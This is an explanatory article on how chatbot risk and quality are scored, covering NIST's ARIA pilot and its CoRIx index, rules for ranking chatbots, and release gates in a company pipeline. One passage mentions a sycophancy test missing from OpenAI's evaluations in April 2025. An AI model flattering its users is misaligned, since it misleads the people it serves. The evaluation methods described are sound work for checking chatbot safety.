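Annotators often couldn't decide whether a violation had occurred. According to the tables that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report, four annotators made 964 risk assessments. In 223 of these they never reached the question about violations, because of their answer to an earlier one. The other 741 divided as follows:

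| Did the application violate its guardrails? | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 25% |
| No | 445 | 60% |
| Unable to determine | 111 | 15% |

The violation rate in these assessments could therefore be from 25%, if none of the undecided cases were violations, to 40%, if all were. A developer who dropped the undecided cases would report 29%.

NIST also reports a set of "calibrated" answers, 49 yes and 218 no, for a violation rate of 18%. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for annotators to discuss difficult cases and settle disagreements by consensus. Where they couldn't agree, NIST would keep their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. The calibrated answers may cover different dialogues from the others, so the lower rate doesn't show that discussion made annotators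 more lenient.

### How the index works

NIST's index, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), is a measurement tree, a structure that Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Branching Out*. The individual answers are at the bottom of the tree, and each score above them summarises the scores directly below it. The designer chooses how to summarise the scores at each level. For example, if four answers form the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2), averaging at both levels gives 2, while taking the maximum at both levels gives 3.

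For the pilot, Greenberg and colleagues calculated the index in five steps:

1. Convert each annotation and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the riskiest.
2. Summarise the answers to each question across dialogues.
3. Summarise the questions into one score from annotators and one from testers.
4. Average these two scores for each test level. Model testing has only the annotators' score.
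5. Take the highest of the three levels.

If $M$ is the score for model testing, $R$ for red teaming and $F$ for field testing, and the subscripts $a$ and $t$ stand for annotators and testers, the last two steps are

$$\text{index} = \max\left(M_a,\ \frac{R_a + R_t}{2},\ \frac{F_a + F_t}{2}\right)$$

NIST published example results for three applications, two of which are in the table. The applications do different tasks, and NIST warns that comparing them isn't meaningful, so the numbers are only useful within one application.

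| Test level | Meal planner: annotators | Meal planner: testers | Meal planner: level | TV: annotators | TV: testers | TV: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 | – | 6.30 | 2.29 | – | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |
| **Index** | | | **6.30** | | | **4.29** |

The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the fixed prompts, where annotators scored five items. The worst score, 9.00, was for failing to operate as claimed. Averaging the three levels instead would have given 4.16. Neither number alone shows that the application did much worse on the fixed prompts than at the other two levels.

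The method for combining scores lower in the tree also matters. For field testers' answers, the published scores fit a median across questions, while the annotators' scores fit a mean. The TV application's users scored it 5.00 on three questions, 1.67 on one and 0.0 on another, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would lower the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, and the index would become 3.55, the red-teaming score. A developer would conclude that attackers, rather than ordinary use, were the main problem.

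Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient". The tree lets readers trace the index down to the questions behind it. Schwartz and colleagues wanted this detail so that strengths in one area wouldn't hide weaknesses in another. Taking the highest level at the top of the tree serves the same purpose.

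Some of this detail may not be useful, though. In field testing, annotators' scores for low-value information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications, and in red teaming all three scored 4.69. The chatbots were different and did different tasks, so such similar results suggest that these scores depended more on the scoring process than on the chatbots.

### Why annotators and users disagreed

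Annotators gave the meal planner 6.30 on fixed prompts, while the people who used it gave it 2.03. To explain the gap, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle scripted single messages badly, or the script may not resemble real meal planning.

The published scores suggest that users' oversights explain only a small part of the gap. Annotators also read the field conversations, and on the five items they scored in both settings, they averaged 6.30 for fixed prompts and 2.84 for field use. About four-fifths of the difference between 6.30 and 2.03 therefore remains when annotators score both sets of dialogues. This estimate is rough because the script had only eight prompts and users answered different questions from annotators.

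The order reverses for the TV application, which scored 2.29 from annotators on fixed prompts and 5.00 from users. Annotators gave the field conversations 2.88 on the same five items, so most of the gap here is between annotators and users.

The users' score probably means that the typical user was neutral. Users rated helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction on seven-point scales, and the middle answer converts to 5.00. When asked whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers, they gave it 0.0, the best possible score. A chatbot that withheld too much could receive these ratings, but so could one that knew little about television.

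The scores in the three published trees come from a small number of people, through questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. Because the trees include no margins of error, Greenberg and colleagues consider them better for describing one chatbot than for ranking several. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty and to explore weighting some items more heavily. In September 2026, it published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

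### Three chatbots and five rules

NIST doesn't set a score that a chatbot must reach, and it did not design the pilot to find the best model, but developers still have to choose between models. Greenberg and colleagues define one cautious way to rank two chatbots whose trees have the same structure. One chatbot counts as less risky only if none of its scores, from the individual answers to the top of the tree, is higher than the other's. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, because each chatbot has a lower score than the other somewhere in the tree.

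In an invented example, a developer must choose between chatbots P, Q and R. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Chatbot | Automated metric | Human rating | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

No chatbot matches or beats another on all three measures, so the developer needs a rule for trading one measure against another. Each chatbot comes first under at least one of five plausible rules.

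| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.757 | R |
| Average with double weight on the automated metric | 0.775 | 0.738 | 0.730 | P |
| Average with double weight on the human rating | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.730 | Q |
| Best worst score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Q |
| Safety gate at 0.95 | Fails | Fails | Passes | R |

A **weighted average** uses every score, so an improvement in any of them counts, and random errors in the separate scores partly cancel. Averaging makes sense when one quality can compensate for another, as when users accept a longer answer because it is clearer. It is reasonable to double the weight on human ratings if the automated metric is known to track them poorly, or on the metric if it checks facts that raters can't.

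The retail system that Kumar M and colleagues describe uses a weighted average. Its LLM judge scores answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, tone and truthfulness, and the overall score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_d w_d\, s_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

where $s_d$ is the score for quality $d$ and $w_d$ is its weight. The system has eight such qualities for ordinary conversations. With equal weights, an answer that scored 5 on seven of them and 1 on truthfulness would average 4.5, although no customer is well served by a friendly, clear and false answer about store policy. Kumar M and colleagues treat safety scores as an optional addition and recommend sending safety-critical answers to human reviewers.

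Equal weighting is a judgment that one point of safety is worth exactly one point on the automated metric. Its effect also depends on the scale of each score. Kumar M and colleagues let users rescale each quality before averaging, for example so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Rescaling the three chatbots' scores this way gives averages of 0.33 for P, 0.46 for Q and 0.42 for R, so Q overtakes R even though the weights are still equal. R's original lead was also so small that it would disappear if R's safety score were 0.95 instead of 0.97, a difference well within the sampling error of most tests.

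The **best worst score** rule picks the chatbot whose lowest score is highest. It resembles the top step of NIST's index and keeps a high score from making up for a low one. It suits a developer who wants a chatbot without a serious weakness and has no good basis for choosing weights. Q wins under this rule because none of its scores is below 0.70.

But the rule assumes that 0.70 is equally good on every measure. If the safety score is the share of safety prompts that a chatbot handles correctly, Q fails a quarter of them, which few developers would accept. A score of 0.65 might be excellent on a very hard exam. The rule also uses only the lowest score, so raising P's automated score from 0.90 to 1.00 would change nothing.

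Using a chatbot's worst score also gives developers a reason to test less, because extra tests can only worsen that score or leave it unchanged. Random errors add to the problem, just as they inflate the best of several Arena scores. If three test levels are equally risky and their scores equally noisy, the highest score averages about 0.85 standard errors above the true risk. If the levels have different amounts of data, the one with the least is the most likely to produce an extreme score by chance. The meal planner's 6.30 came from a level with only eight scripted prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that small samples contributed to it.

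Gates let the developer set a different minimum for each measure. They suit requirements that the developer won't sacrifice for better results elsewhere. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes an overall readiness score but lets certain failures block a release whatever the score is. It argues that without this rule, a developer risks "averaging away a non negotiable defect".

Where a gate is set can decide the result, just as weights can. With a safety gate of 0.95, the developer gets R, which is mediocre at everything except safety. If the developer lowers the gate to 0.75, Q and R both pass, and Q wins with the higher average on the other two measures, 0.75 to 0.65.

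One remedy is to put a gate on every measure, as *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for high-stakes uses of language models, requires. If the developer demands 0.95 for safety and 0.70 for the other two measures, none of the three chatbots passes. *MERCI Cards* treats stopping without a release as a legitimate result, whereas ranking by an average always puts some chatbot first, even if all of them are bad.

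Developers also need to decide what happens when a result is missing. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a system for chatbots that answer from stored documents, a test without evidence can't lead to an automatic release. Each metric can be set to inform developers, require a review or block the release. Some failures, such as leaking personal data, always block it, even if that test is set only to inform. This rule protects against careless settings but not against a missing test, like the sycophancy test that OpenAI's blocking evaluations lacked in April 2025.

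### A release pipeline built on gates

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes how these rules worked for one company's internal chatbot for marketing and data analysis. Whenever developers merged new code, software ran a set of test questions through the chatbot and calculated five measures.

| Measure | Minimum for release | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
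| Tasks completed with a useful answer | 80% | Earlier versions managed about 92–95% |
| Research conversations in which the chatbot kept track of the context | 90% | Users nearly always notice when it doesn't |
| Response time | 95% of replies within 15 seconds | Testers gave up on slower replies |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | Leaves room for borderline requests |
| Answers with evidence, where the task needs it | 80% | Earlier versions managed 88–95% |

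A version that passes all five gates gets a PROMOTE decision. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the decision is ROLLBACK and the software rejects the version. In all other cases the decision is HOLD, and engineers decide what to do.

The study covers 38 test runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. Two early versions got a ROLLBACK because the chatbot had largely stopped providing evidence for its answers. Without the evidence gate, both would have passed. An average of all five measures might also have hidden the fault, since the other four were acceptable.

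Maiorano originally measured success and helpfulness separately, but merged the two measures because they relied on the same checks for problems and ranked all 38 runs identically. With gates, the duplicate was only redundant, but in an average it would have unintentionally given task success double weight.

The gates are better at catching broken versions than slightly worse ones. Success could fall from 95% to 81% without stopping a release. Maiorano describes the safety gate as "near-zero tolerance", yet a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would only be put on hold, because the threshold for a ROLLBACK is a 66.5% pass rate. The number of tests also limits what the gate can detect. Even with 100 safety questions, a version with a true pass rate of 93% would pass the gate about 29% of the time, and the full question bank never had more than 133 questions. The bank grew from 59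 questions and became harder, so the same 80% threshold was stricter in later runs.

To check the gates, Maiorano had two people and an LLM judge assess 60 cases. The judge's verdicts barely agreed with those of the gates, with a kappa of 0.13. Maiorano attributes this to slow replies and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which a judge can't detect by reading the answer. This explains why the gates failed answers that the judge accepted. But the judge also found poor answers that the gates had missed, so a version could pass all five gates and still give users bad answers.

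A follow-up on the same chatbot, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), adds two more layers of tests. Its stated rule is that all three layers must reach PROMOTE before a release and a ROLLBACK from any of them blocks it, but only the first layer is enforced automatically. The other two produce reports, and people decide how much weight to give them.
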